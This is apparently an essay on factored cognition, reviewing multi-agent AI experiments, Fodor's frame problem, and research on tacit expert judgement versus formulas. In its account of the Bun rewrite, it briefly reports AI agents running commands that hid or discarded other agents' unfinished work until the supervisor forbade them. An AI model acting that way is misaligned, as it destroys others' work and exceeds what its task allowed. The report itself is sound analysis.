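In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let agents decide how to split multiplications of five-digit and six-digit numbers. Some agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and others voted on the proposals. The system kept splitting problems this way up to a fixed depth, then solved the smallest ones and combined their answers, again using votes. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones, more than a single agent solved.

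These agents found a workable way to split up the task, but they had an advantage over workers who know only addition. A language model has almost certainly read many explanations of long multiplication during training, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can apply a familiar method than that they can find a new one.

Voting is also less suitable for new ideas than for moves in a puzzle, since it favours the most common answer. Suppose one of 50 agents thinks of a good way to divide a problem, while 20 others agree on a plausible way that fails. The vote will choose the way that fails. But if each proposal is easy to test, one good idea in 50 is enough. The improvement from hints in the tests of Recursive Language Models suggests that a good division can be worth many failed proposals.

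By April 2026 Cognition had come to support some kinds of teamwork. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still found that agents editing a program in parallel rarely work well, but he reported good results when one agent does all the writing and others advise it. For example, a second agent reviews each set of changes that Devin makes and finds two bugs on average, about 58 per cent of them severe. The review works best when the second agent hasn't seen the first agent's instructions or reasoning. According to Yan, the reviewer then has to work out from the code alone what the program does, so it can question mistakes in the original request. It also has a shorter context, in which models tend to reason better.

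Asking for help was harder. Cognition let a fast, cheap model consult a stronger one, but the weaker model often failed to identify when it needed help or what question to send. Results were better when it sent its entire context with a broad question such as "what should I do?" than when it selected the relevant facts itself. An agent in a tree has a similar problem, because it can delegate a difficulty only if it detects it. In Ought's thought experiment, however, the helpers are copies with the same ability, and Cognition found that consultation worked well between two strong models.

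Cognition also has a version of Devin that divides a large job among other copies of Devin and coordinates them. It is one of the more direct tests of whether agents can divide a job themselves, but Yan doesn't report success rates. At first the managing agent gave overly detailed instructions despite its limited knowledge of the code, and it treated the workers as if they had all the information it had. The workers did not pass on discoveries that affected the others' jobs. Cognition had to address each of these faults separately and was still working on them.

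Yan thought the most spectacular demonstrations, in which many agents built a web browser or a compiler, were unrepresentative because the results were easy to check. In most software projects, people also have to judge what the program should do.

### Translating Bun into Rust

A project that Jarred Sumner directed in May 2026 shows what agents can do when an existing program settles most of those judgements. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had recurred in Bun. He estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the rewrite in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used a model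 that it had not yet released.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common patterns from the Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for all the agents. The guide largely answers Yan's objection about conflicting decisions, because it already contained many of the choices that separate agents might have made differently.

A harder problem was deciding which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory, and for how long. The answer can depend on code in several files, so agents traced how the program used each stored item, two reviewers checked each conclusion, and the results went into a table. An agent translating a single file could then look up a short entry instead of examining much of the program. This worked because the designers knew exactly what each translator would need to know about the rest of the program.

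Sumner tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made corrections. The agents shared a single copy of the project, and about two minutes into the full run, some began using commands that hid or discarded the others' unfinished work. Sumner had Claude forbid these commands and then divided the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents on each.

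The agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked when the first translation was complete. Further rounds of agents dealt with compiler errors, got individual commands running and then worked through Bun's tests. The tests contain about a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could show whether the translation behaved like the original.

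The result seems to have been good enough for widespread use. Sumner said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had used the Rust version since 17 June and that almost nobody had noticed. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, checked his copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been officially released, along with the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

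The port is much closer to ordinary work than the Towers of Hanoi, and it shows that agents who each see little of a very large job can do it in parts. But Bun's original developers had already divided it into files, and the old code specified what each new file had to do. Sumner also supervised the process for most of the 11 days. When he noticed a recurring fault, he had Claude change the agents' procedure instead of correcting the code by hand. As with the crowd workers in Turkomatic, a person who could see the whole task kept improving how it was divided.

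## Judgements on which anything known may bear

Sumner could give Bun's translators a short table because he knew which facts about the rest of the program would matter to each file. Often nobody knows in advance which facts will matter to a judgement. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled the 730 kilometres from Geneva to central Italy in about 60 nanoseconds less than light would take. One good reason to doubt the result came from astronomy. In 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light-years away had reached the Earth about three hours before its light. At the speed OPERA had measured, they would have arrived about four years before it. The physicists eventually found that a badly connected fibre-optic cable had distorted their timing.

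A judgement is *global* if nobody can say beforehand which known facts bear on it. It may depend on only a few facts and have a low interaction order. The facts about the star and the cable can each be stated in a sentence, but an agent with an enormous workspace might still not think to look up supernovae or check that cable. The state of the lamp with 1,000 switches depends on many facts, but it is not global, because anyone who knows the rule can list them. In a tree, the difficulty arises whenever an agent writes a subquestion, because the agent has to choose what to include and what to ask for before knowing what will matter.

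### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that human beliefs are generally open in this way. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he contrasted how beliefs are formed with how *modules* work. Modules are specialised mental mechanisms, such as those for early vision and for parsing sentences. A module is *informationally encapsulated*, which means it can use only its input and its own store of information, whatever else the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

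His argument has three premises:

1. Belief formation is *isotropic*: any fact a person accepts may turn out to be relevant to any belief they are considering.
2. It is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine: how well a belief is supported depends on the person's beliefs as a whole, for instance on which conclusion would keep the whole simplest.
3. An encapsulated module can use only a limited part of what the person knows.

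If these claims are true, modules cannot settle what a person believes, and some unencapsulated process must. The OPERA result illustrates both properties. An old observation of a star was relevant to a measurement in a tunnel, and physicists were right to demand unusually strong evidence because so much of physics rests on the theory the result contradicted.

Fodor also concluded that cognitive science had little hope of explaining such a process, because a person has far too many beliefs to search, even when deciding whether to take an umbrella. *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) sets out to refute this conclusion.

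This is a version of the *frame problem*. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original, narrower problem in 1969. A program that reasoned in formal logic needed statements not only that painting an object changes its colour, but also that painting doesn't change its shape, its location or unrelated objects. Researchers had largely solved this by the 1990s. Philosophers kept the name for the wider problem of finding what is relevant without examining everything that is not.

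Daniel Dennett illustrated this problem in 1984 with a robot that has to fetch an object from a room where a bomb is about to explode. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out every consequence before it acts. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting on a proof about the wagon's wheels, when the bomb explodes. A third robot is meant to consider only relevant consequences, but the bomb destroys it while it is going through thousands of irrelevant ones and listing each as something to ignore.

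An agent with 100 subquestions could fail in much the same ways. It could overlook a fact it has access to, or use up its subquestions on consequences that do not matter or on asking which facts it can safely ignore.

### How well people do it

People do not review all their beliefs before making up their minds. *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on Fodor's book, objects that Fodor credited his own beliefs with an integrity that the commentator could not find in their own. Dietrich and Fields similarly argue that Fodor's position commits him to an ideal of rationality. In the doctoral thesis *Framing the web* (2014), Stephens proposes that people revise their beliefs with quick rules of thumb. These keep the work manageable but cause systematic errors, so that some beliefs hardly ever change and some contradictions persist. Stephens cites research on delusions and distorted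 memories as support.

A tree therefore does not have to meet Fodor's ideal to match a person. But Shanahan and Baars point out that human error does not remove the problem. People often think of the relevant fact from an unrelated subject within seconds, and a theory of thought has to explain how. A tree meant to replace one person's thinking needs some way of doing the same.

Peter Carruthers argues in *On Fodor's Problem* that Fodor exaggerated the difficulty by modelling individual thought on science. Science is a social activity that relies on written records and takes months, years or even centuries, whereas a person thinking alone has seconds or minutes and often no written aids. This weakens Fodor's case about individual minds, but the comparison with science is fair for factored cognition, which has to handle research as well as everyday judgements.

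Science regularly connects distant facts although no scientist knows more than a small part of it, and OPERA's physicists did not have to observe the exploding star themselves. This is good evidence that a global judgement does not need one person who knows everything. It is much weaker evidence that agents who each stay for 15 minutes could reach such a judgement together, because scientists work in a field for decades, and they read papers and attend talks that nobody chose for their bearing on a particular question.

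### What a workspace can do that a module cannot

A bounded agent resembles a module in that it has access to only a small part of the information in the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* gives Fodor's list of nine features of modules, and some of the other features do not fit bounded agents. A module is specific to one domain, and the rest of the mind has only limited access to what happens inside it. An agent in a tree can work on anything, and everything written in a workspace is open to inspection.

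The most important difference is that an agent in a workspace can ask for more information. A person's visual system has no way to obtain a ruler measurement, but an agent who doubts that two lines are unequal can have somebody measure them. Fodor's third premise is therefore false of a tree with subquestions and pointers, because no fact is permanently out of an agent's reach, although the agent still has to know that a fact is worth asking for.

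Agents also bring their own background knowledge, which for a human worker means everything an educated adult has learned. A physicist given only a one-line question about OPERA might well remember the 1987 supernova. Anything the workers knew when they started can therefore bear on each step. The objection applies mainly to what agents discover during the work, because those discoveries are in other agents' workspaces.

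Some philosophers after Fodor have argued that the mind is modular throughout, including the parts responsible for thought. If they are right, people already make global judgements by combining the work of limited parts. That would show that these judgements can be divided, though the parts might be nothing like the small, meaningful steps a supervisor could check.

### The colleague who has left the meeting

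Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, made the objection about discoveries in a discussion with Rafael Harth, shortly before Harth (2020) introduced a series of essays on the subject in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*. Byrnes pictured understanding as a great many small processes that run in parallel and act only when they recognise a situation. When a chess player looks at a position, one process may suggest protecting the queen and another moving a pawn. Thinking about the pawn move brings a new position to mind, and further processes respond to that.

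Byrnes compared this to a team meeting in which someone says nothing until a colleague proposes an idea that she tried last week, and then immediately says that it did not work. Under factored cognition, he argued, she would present a report and leave, so she would not be in the room if something she knew became relevant an hour later. For this reason he called himself "cautiously pessimistic" about factored cognition, though he granted that it might work. Harth had reached similar conclusions but replied that the problem might still have a solution.

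In an example from Byrnes, programmers can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, though it is not quite true, because they notice the exceptions as they come up. File paths trigger one habit of thought, graphical interface code another, and calls to the operating system a third.

Suppose a tree has to write a program that records measurements on both Macs and Windows computers. One agent, asked whether Python works the same on both, answers that it generally does. Much later, another agent receives the task "Write a line that saves the results in a file named after the current time". It chooses names like "results 14:30", which work on a Mac, but Windows does not allow colons in file names. Both agents are copies of the same person and know this, but the first never sees the file name, and the second doesn't know that the program must also run on Windows.

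The agent who wrote the task could have mentioned Windows but had no reason to think it mattered for naming a file. If every workspace began with a page of general requirements, like the guide that Bun's translators shared, the second agent would probably have noticed the mistake. Such a page works for requirements that someone recognises as important at the start. The listener's failed attempt last week is harder to include, because it mattered to nobody until her colleague had the same idea.

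Another participant in the discussion suggested a longer report, in which an agent would work for an hour and then write down for the next one everything it had figured out. He thought this would count as dividing the problem, though probably inefficiently. Harth regarded a short answer as the mark of a good subproblem. An hour spent studying a chess position yields many half-formed ideas, but an agent asked about one bishop move may only need to answer that it is terrible. Short answers make a division efficient, but they also leave out half-formed ideas that might matter later.

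Another remedy is Christiano's preferred version of HCH, in which an agent can consult the same copies repeatedly and tell other agents whom to ask. Harth expected this to help with missing context. The listener could then answer follow-up questions, but she would still be absent when her colleague proposes the idea, so someone present would have to think of calling her.

### Asking what else could matter

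An agent can also delegate the search for relevant facts by asking "What else could bear on this?", which is a good question for many problems. Someone asked this about OPERA's result would probably suggest checking the equipment, which leads towards the cable, and looking for other measurements of the speed of neutrinos, which leads to the supernova. Neither suggestion requires special insight, because faulty equipment is a common cause of surprising results and astronomers had already published the supernova observation as evidence about neutrinos.

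Asking for advice on what to consider becomes less useful as the work goes on. Harth noted that an agent who asks later has to include everything it has found so far, which makes the message long and the subquestion less independent. The agent who answers also has to know what others have found. Harth added that a discovery two levels down may matter more to the original problem than to the question that prompted it, but the agent who made it reports only what the intermediate question required, so nobody higher up learns of it. He believed that a central concept in his own series had started as a footnote.

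Storing every finding in a searchable record would avoid some of this loss. Shanahan and Baars argue that Fodor was wrong to think a large store of beliefs is necessarily slow to search. A program that searches n sorted entries by halving the range at each step needs about log₂ n steps, or about 30 for a billion entries. Search engines already take only a fraction of a second to find every page, among billions, that contains a few given words.

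But the searcher has to know which words to use. A search for "neutrino speed" finds the supernova, but a search for "name a file after the time" may miss a note headed "Problems with Windows". In *NoLiMa*, language models' accuracy on long texts fell when questions and answers shared few words, which suggests that current models have a similar weakness.

Shanahan and Baars acknowledge a harder case, in which a relevant conclusion can follow from several stored beliefs even though none of them looks relevant. They reply that people miss many such conclusions too, and that Fodor's problem arises even for the relevant facts people do find. That is a fair reply to Fodor, but a tree meant to do better than one person would also need to find some of the conclusions people miss.

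### Broadcasting to everyone

Shanahan and Baars think Fodor and Dennett were wrong to imagine a single process that has to pick out the relevant facts one at a time. Their alternative is *global workspace theory*, which Baars proposed in the 1980s. It holds that many specialised processes work in parallel and compete to put information into a shared space, which sends it to all of them. This global workspace is nearly the opposite of a workspace in Ought's sense, since every process can read it.

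When someone looks at an inkblot, for example, a process that constantly checks for elephant shapes responds by itself, so no central process has to test for a face, then a butterfly, and eventually an elephant. Each process assesses its own relevance, and a selection mechanism admits only the strongest response to the shared space. The listener in Byrnes's meeting behaves in essentially the same way.

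A tree can imitate this with an ordinary subquestion. Suppose 20 agents each hold 50 of the detective's 1,000 statements. The detective sends all of them the suspect's claim that he watched the 8:15 leave and asks whether anything they hold bears on it. The agent with the railway's log replies that the 8:15 left at 8:55. The detective then asks them about a man who was on the platform at 8:55, and another agent finds the neighbour's statement that he was at her house. The two rounds take 40 calls, while covering every set of three statements takes at least 8,478 contexts. The agent with the log also no longer needs to know in advance that the delay is important.

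Searching the whole record for each question takes many calls but is far from impossible. The number of calls grows in proportion to the size of the record. A million notes in batches of 50 require 20,000 calls per question, so 100 questions require two million, about twice the number of people in a tree with three levels of delegation. If one batch in 100 produces a false alarm, each question yields about 200 useless replies, which a few more agents can sort through.

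Computer models of analogy show how a quick first pass can reduce the effort of searching memory. Analogies make this search hard because the useful memory may come from an entirely different subject. In MAC/FAC, short for "many are called, few are chosen", a crude comparison selects a few promising memories and a slower one checks how well their structure matches the problem. All the memories can be compared with the problem at the same time, so with enough processors the wait does not grow with their number. An earlier model, ARCS, was less efficient because, in the worst case, doubling the number of memories quadrupled the work of setting up its comparisons.

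The evidence from the brain is less direct. Shanahan and Baars cite dozens of imaging studies in which conscious perception activated much more of the brain than unconscious perception did. In one study, words activated only visual word areas when people did not consciously see them, but also activated parietal and frontal regions when they did. This supports the claim that conscious information spreads widely. It does not show that the processes receiving the information can detect when their own knowledge is relevant, and a tree depends on that ability.

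Recognising an elephant is relatively easy for a process that does nothing else, but an agent with 50 notes has to recognise any way in which any of them might matter. The detective succeeds because each reply suggests the next question. But an agent who is told about one of the lamp's 1,000 switches has no reason to mention another, so broadcasting does not help anyone discover the rule.

Broadcasting also deals better with isotropy than with Fodor's Quinean property. Each agent in a tree could list the established results that would have to change if OPERA's measurement were right, and these could be counted. But the total would not show whether one change to relativity might account for hundreds of these results at once or each would need a separate repair. An agent would have to think of a change worth checking and broadcast it, and the agents could then divide up the work of checking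 which results it saves.

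## Expert judgement that cannot be put into words

Broadcasting a question brings back only what agents can write down, and experts often know more than that. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first couldn't say. This is *tacit judgement*, which a person makes reliably without being able to say what it is based on.

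Sceptics argue that factored cognition must lose such judgements. Agents in a tree share only what they write to each other, so if an expert can't state the grounds for a judgement, the other agents won't have them.

But the nurse can still state her conclusion. "This baby is probably infected" is a short message, and a doctor can act on it without knowing what she noticed. A bounded agent can use whatever intuition it has within a single step. A tree of experts loses a tacit judgement only if the judgement needs more input than one step allows. Suppose the nurse's impression builds up over an eight-hour shift. If 32 agents watched the baby for 15 minutes each, none of them would form that impression, and they might not know which details to record for someone else.

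An unexplained conclusion is also hard for other agents to use. If the blood test comes back normal, they can't tell whether the result undermines the nurse's reasons or has nothing to do with them. And a supervisor can't approve each step of the reasoning when the reasons are hidden.

Experts can sometimes give their reasons when asked the right questions. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, who studied the nurses, took them through specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a widely used training programme. So at least part of what the nurses knew could be written down. This doesn't show that a newcomer with a list of cues judges as well as an experienced nurse. The interviews also relied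 on nurses who remembered many cases, whereas an agent that forms an impression in a workspace and never returns can't be interviewed later.

### Hidden steps and primitives

In the essay *Intuition*, Harth doubts that intuition is a special kind of thinking. The essay responds to Rohin Shah, who had suggested that people like the mathematician Ramanujan, who seemed to see answers instantly, were the hard cases for factored cognition.

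Intuition usually means gaining knowledge without conscious reasoning. Harth objects that this definition covers almost everything the mind does. Someone who reads "8 × 5" thinks "forty" without any awareness of how, and someone who pictures a hammer has no idea how the image came about. He proposes that people call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards, however they reached it.

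One of his examples is a mathematical conjecture that someone immediately feels is true. When asked why, the person thinks for two minutes and finds a short proof. The proof can't be the original reason for the belief, but from then on the person will cite it instead of intuition. This fits Harth's account well, since the explanation has changed but the origin of the belief has not. It is also an easy case for a tree, because other agents can use the proof without knowing where the idea came from. If the person never finds a proof, they have only a hunch.

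Another example, catching a ball, fits Harth's rule less well. Most people can't explain how they know where to run, so by his rule they should call it intuition, but they usually don't. He answers that catching a ball doesn't feel impressive enough to need explaining, and that someone who studied the problem closely might start to call it intuition. That is plausible, but it makes the label depend on what people find impressive as well as on what they can explain.

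The ball also shows that a procedure can be simple to write down even if the person using it can't describe it. Harth supposes that the brain does something like Newtonian physics. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that a fielder could use a much simpler rule. Suppose a ball stays in the air for time T, moves horizontally at speed v and meets no air resistance. At time t its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its distance from the landing place is v(T − t). For someone standing at the landing place, the tangent of the angle at which they look up is the height divided by the distance, or gt/2v, which grows at a steady rate. A fielder who runs so that this tangent keeps growing steadily will reach the landing place without calculating where it is, though few fielders could describe the rule.

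Harth borrows the term *primitives* from the alignment researcher Alex Turner for computations that a person's brain can perform without conscious involvement. The person is not aware of any smaller steps within a primitive, but it need not correspond to any single thing in the brain. Primitives differ from person to person. For example, many programmers know immediately that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while most other people would have to work it out by repeated doubling.

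Since nobody can divide their own primitives, Harth thinks a tree must either help its workers develop new ones, which usually takes far longer than a workspace allows, or use those they already have. An expert worker starts with a good stock of them. Indivisible primitives are not in themselves an obstacle, as long as each one fits into a single step. HCH always included such a step, because at every level one person has to solve a problem in their head using the answers from below.

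### What chess masters recognise

The best-studied intuitive judgements are those of chess players, and they are quick. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes, the time one of Ought's workers would have.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to identify the familiar groups of pieces that help stronger players remember real positions but not random ones. Besides testing memory, they had three players, ranging from novice to master, copy a position that stayed in view. They used the players' glances at the board and long pauses during recall to infer which pieces each player had grouped together. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which takes about a decade of serious play.

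Textbooks later reported that skill makes no difference to recall of random positions. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found this slightly wrong. They collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for at most ten seconds. In 12 of them, the strongest group remembered more pieces than the weakest, which would happen by chance about once in 600 times. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, in which the novice placed three pieces and the master two.

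The difference is small, however. Chess players rated 400 Elo points higher recall about one more piece from random positions and about five more from real ones. Gobet and Simon think the difference on random positions supports the original theory, because someone who knows more patterns will more often find one that has arisen by chance. In their computer simulations, recall of random positions also improved as the program learned more patterns from real games.

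Dennis Holding, a critic of the theory, put more emphasis on searching ahead, which agents could probably divide up more easily. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* replies that his account of search lacks mechanisms that pattern recognition could supply. *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) points out that skilled players also do fairly well in very fast games and against many opponents at once, when they have little time to look ahead.

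Chess supports the sceptics' claim that experts can't pass on everything they know. A master could hardly put 50,000 patterns into a note for an amateur, and probably couldn't list most of them. But chess is a poor example of judgement that doesn't fit into a workspace, because a position has at most 32 pieces and a tree that includes a master can show them the whole position.

A tree without a master would have to rely much more on search, as IBM's computer Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, using evaluation rules that grandmasters had helped to refine. So tiny explicit steps can replace much of a master's judgement, but in one second Deep Blue examined about 200 positions for every person in a tree with three levels of delegation.

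### When an unexplained judgement deserves trust

Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition went wrong, and Klein for studies of firefighters and other professionals whose intuition was often right. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. In their view, skilled intuition develops only if the environment contains valid cues, which are signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

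Experienced commanders of fire crews meet both conditions. They usually thought of only one option, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to choose between two. They recognized a resemblance to earlier fires, which suggested a course of action, and then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. By contrast, the political experts in Philip Tetlock's research made long-term forecasts no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the events being forecast are too complex to predict.

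People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and was often right. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he was probably spreading the disease himself.

Even within one profession, skill varies from task to task. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found expertise in groups such as livestock judges, test pilots and mathematicians, but poor performance in groups such as stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

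Confidence is not a reliable guide to which intuitions are skilled, because people tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. This could be a serious problem for a tree that accepts unexplained judgements. But other agents can ask whether the environment is regular, whether the expert has had enough practice in it, and how often the expert's earlier judgements were right. They can answer these questions without knowing the grounds for the judgement, so they can treat the expert somewhat like a measuring instrument with a known error rate.

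The two conditions also weaken the sceptics' argument on some of the tasks factored cognition is meant to help with. Economic policymakers get slow and ambiguous feedback, so losing an economist's unexplained feeling about a policy may not matter much. Mathematicians can find out much sooner whether a proof works, so a tree that ignored their hunches would probably lose more.

### Formulas against clinicians

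Psychologists have often tested whether explicit rules can replace an expert's overall impression. In *clinical* prediction, a person weighs the information informally. In *mechanical* or *statistical* prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the information. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two methods, for outcomes including academic success and violence. The statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

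Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein give the counts for the 136 studies:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical prediction better | 63 | 46% |
| No difference | 65 | 48% |
| Clinical prediction better | 8 | 6% |

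The clinicians could consider everything together and use any hunch they liked, but in 94 per cent of the studies they did no better than a formula. This is good evidence against the view that explicit reasoning must lose what experts know.

In most of these tasks, though, the outcome was hard to predict by any method, and the formulas were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein think formulas have a clear advantage when cues are weak, because people miss weak cues or use them inconsistently. Formulas also do better when an environment is so predictable that people make mistakes only when their attention lapses. The sceptics' best examples, such as the nurses and the fire commanders, lie between these extremes. Kahneman and Klein add that the comparisons have not shown clinicians overlooking strong cues that a formula used.

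Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease separates experts' ability to notice relevant features from their ability to combine them into an overall judgement. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded a number of features and then rated how severe the disease was overall. All the patients eventually died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long they lived. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a formula that combined the features recorded by the same doctors did predict it. The doctors evidently noticed features that mattered but combined them poorly in their overall ratings.

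### Why simple addition does so well

Dawes compared judges with several kinds of *linear model*, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One kind imitates a judge, with weights estimated from that judge's own predictions. Another uses random weights, except that each input counts in the right direction. A third gives every input the same weight. In the last kind, researchers fit the weights to known outcomes and test them on new cases. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

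| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

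The judges' figure for faculty ratings is the least reliable, because only 23 students had usable ratings from the admissions committee. The committee had also rejected the applicants it thought weakest, which makes it harder to see how good its judgement was.

It may seem odd that a model of a judge can do better than the judge, since it contains nothing that the judge didn't supply. The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent and the model is not. Suppose a judge follows a fixed policy but adds random errors, so that two judgements of the same case correlate at q. The correlation between a single judgement and the outcome is then:

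r(judgement) = r(policy) × √q

In Illinois, the models of the judges averaged 0.50 and the judges 0.33. If inconsistency explained the whole difference, q would be about 0.44.

A tree could reduce this noise by averaging several independent judgements, without finding out what the policy is. Averaging n judgements raises q to nq/(1 + (n − 1)q). Ten judgements would raise it from 0.44 to 0.89, and the correlation with the outcome from 0.33 to about 0.47. Like voting in MAKER, averaging helps only with errors that differ from one judgement to the next.

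Dawes knew of one published exception. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt. They classified 44.4 companies correctly on average, compared with 43.3 for the models based on their judgements. When Lewis Goldberg adjusted the financial figures for their very uneven distributions, most of the models did better than the officers. Using the ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave 48 correct classifications.

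The exact weights matter surprisingly little. If X and Y are unrelated and equally variable, the sums 2X + Y and X + 2Y give one of them twice the weight of the other in opposite ways, yet they still correlate at 0.80. Adding also brings together many weak signs. If each of M inputs correlates with the outcome at r and with each of the others at c, their sum correlates with the outcome at:

Mr / √(M + M(M − 1)c)

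With four inputs, r = 0.3 and c = 0.2, this is 0.47, so combining four rather poor predictors gives a much better one without anyone having to judge how they fit together.

The ellipses are a harder test because their value was not a sum. The experimenters calculated it as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are size, eccentricity and greyness, so the effect of each property depends on the other two. Simple addition still reached 0.97, compared with 0.84 for people who received the correct answer after every attempt. Addition works because more of any property raises the value, whatever the other two are.

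Parity has no such regularity, because whether flipping one of the lamp's 1,000 switches turns it on or off depends on all the others. The best linear model therefore gives every switch a weight of zero. So the success of simple formulas is evidence about problems in which each fact supports the same answer whatever the other facts are. Fact-checking, one of Ought's difficult problems, may often be like this, because a reliable witness's support usually makes a claim more likely whatever else is known. But when one discovery reverses the meaning of another, adding up separate assessments can give the wrong answer.

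### What experts still have to supply

Somebody has to choose a formula's inputs, decide whether each one raises or lowers the result, and measure them. Dawes thought experts excel at this. The doctors who examined biopsies had to recognise the features under a microscope, and that recognition may have been just as tacit as their overall ratings. Replacing the final judgement with a formula moves tacit judgement into smaller steps, which are more likely to fit into a workspace.

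Denver's choice of a police bullet in the 1970s shows how such a division can work. The police wanted a hollow-point bullet that was more likely to stop someone from firing back, and critics said it caused far worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and called on ballistics experts for support. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated what a bullet should achieve from what each bullet does. Policymakers identified three considerations: stopping a gunman, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three without having to say which was best.

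The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each consideration should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was more effective than the one in use and less likely to cause injury, and all the parties accepted it. Nobody had to be an expert in both policy and ballistics. The weights probably mattered less than the choice of considerations, since all but eight bullets were clearly inferior to another, and any sensible weighting would have picked one of the eight.

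This approach is harder to use on a new research problem. Kahneman and Klein note that building a reliable formula requires an adequate list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Equal weights remove the need for past outcomes, as Dawes points out, but somebody still has to know which variables to look for. The Denver policymakers could name three considerations when asked, but someone judging whether a new mathematical approach is promising may not be able to name any.

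Experts also have to notice when a formula doesn't apply. Meehl imagined one that gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg will ignore the formula. Kahneman and Klein count recognising an unusual situation as a mark of real expertise, and give the example of physicians who sense that a case fits no familiar category and start looking for the true diagnosis. Every agent who records an input in a tree could also report anything odd. But the agent would need to see enough of the case to notice that something was odd, and might not be able to say why it seemed so.

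## Concepts that take a long time to learn

A physician has usually seen thousands of cases that fit familiar categories before being able to sense that one does not. A worker in Ought's thought experiment has only 15 minutes, which is too short to acquire that sense. In the talk *Factored Cognition*, Stuhlmüller considered problems of this kind particularly challenging and gave the example of an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook.

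Harth uses such an exercise from linear algebra in his essays. An *operator* T moves the points of seven-dimensional space while preserving addition and scaling. T² means applying T twice, and I leaves every point where it is. The task is to prove that T² + T + I is never *nilpotent*, meaning that no number of repeated applications sends every point to zero.

The solution is short. In a space with an odd number of dimensions, every operator has an *eigenvector*, an arrow that the operator multiplies by some number λ. T² + T + I multiplies the same arrow by λ² + λ + 1. That number equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, so it is at least ¾. Repeatedly multiplying an arrow by a positive number never turns it into zero.

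A student who has worked with eigenvectors for weeks may see this within a minute, because eigenvectors often help with questions about applying an operator repeatedly. A newcomer can look up the definitions in 15 minutes and still have no reason to think of eigenvectors.

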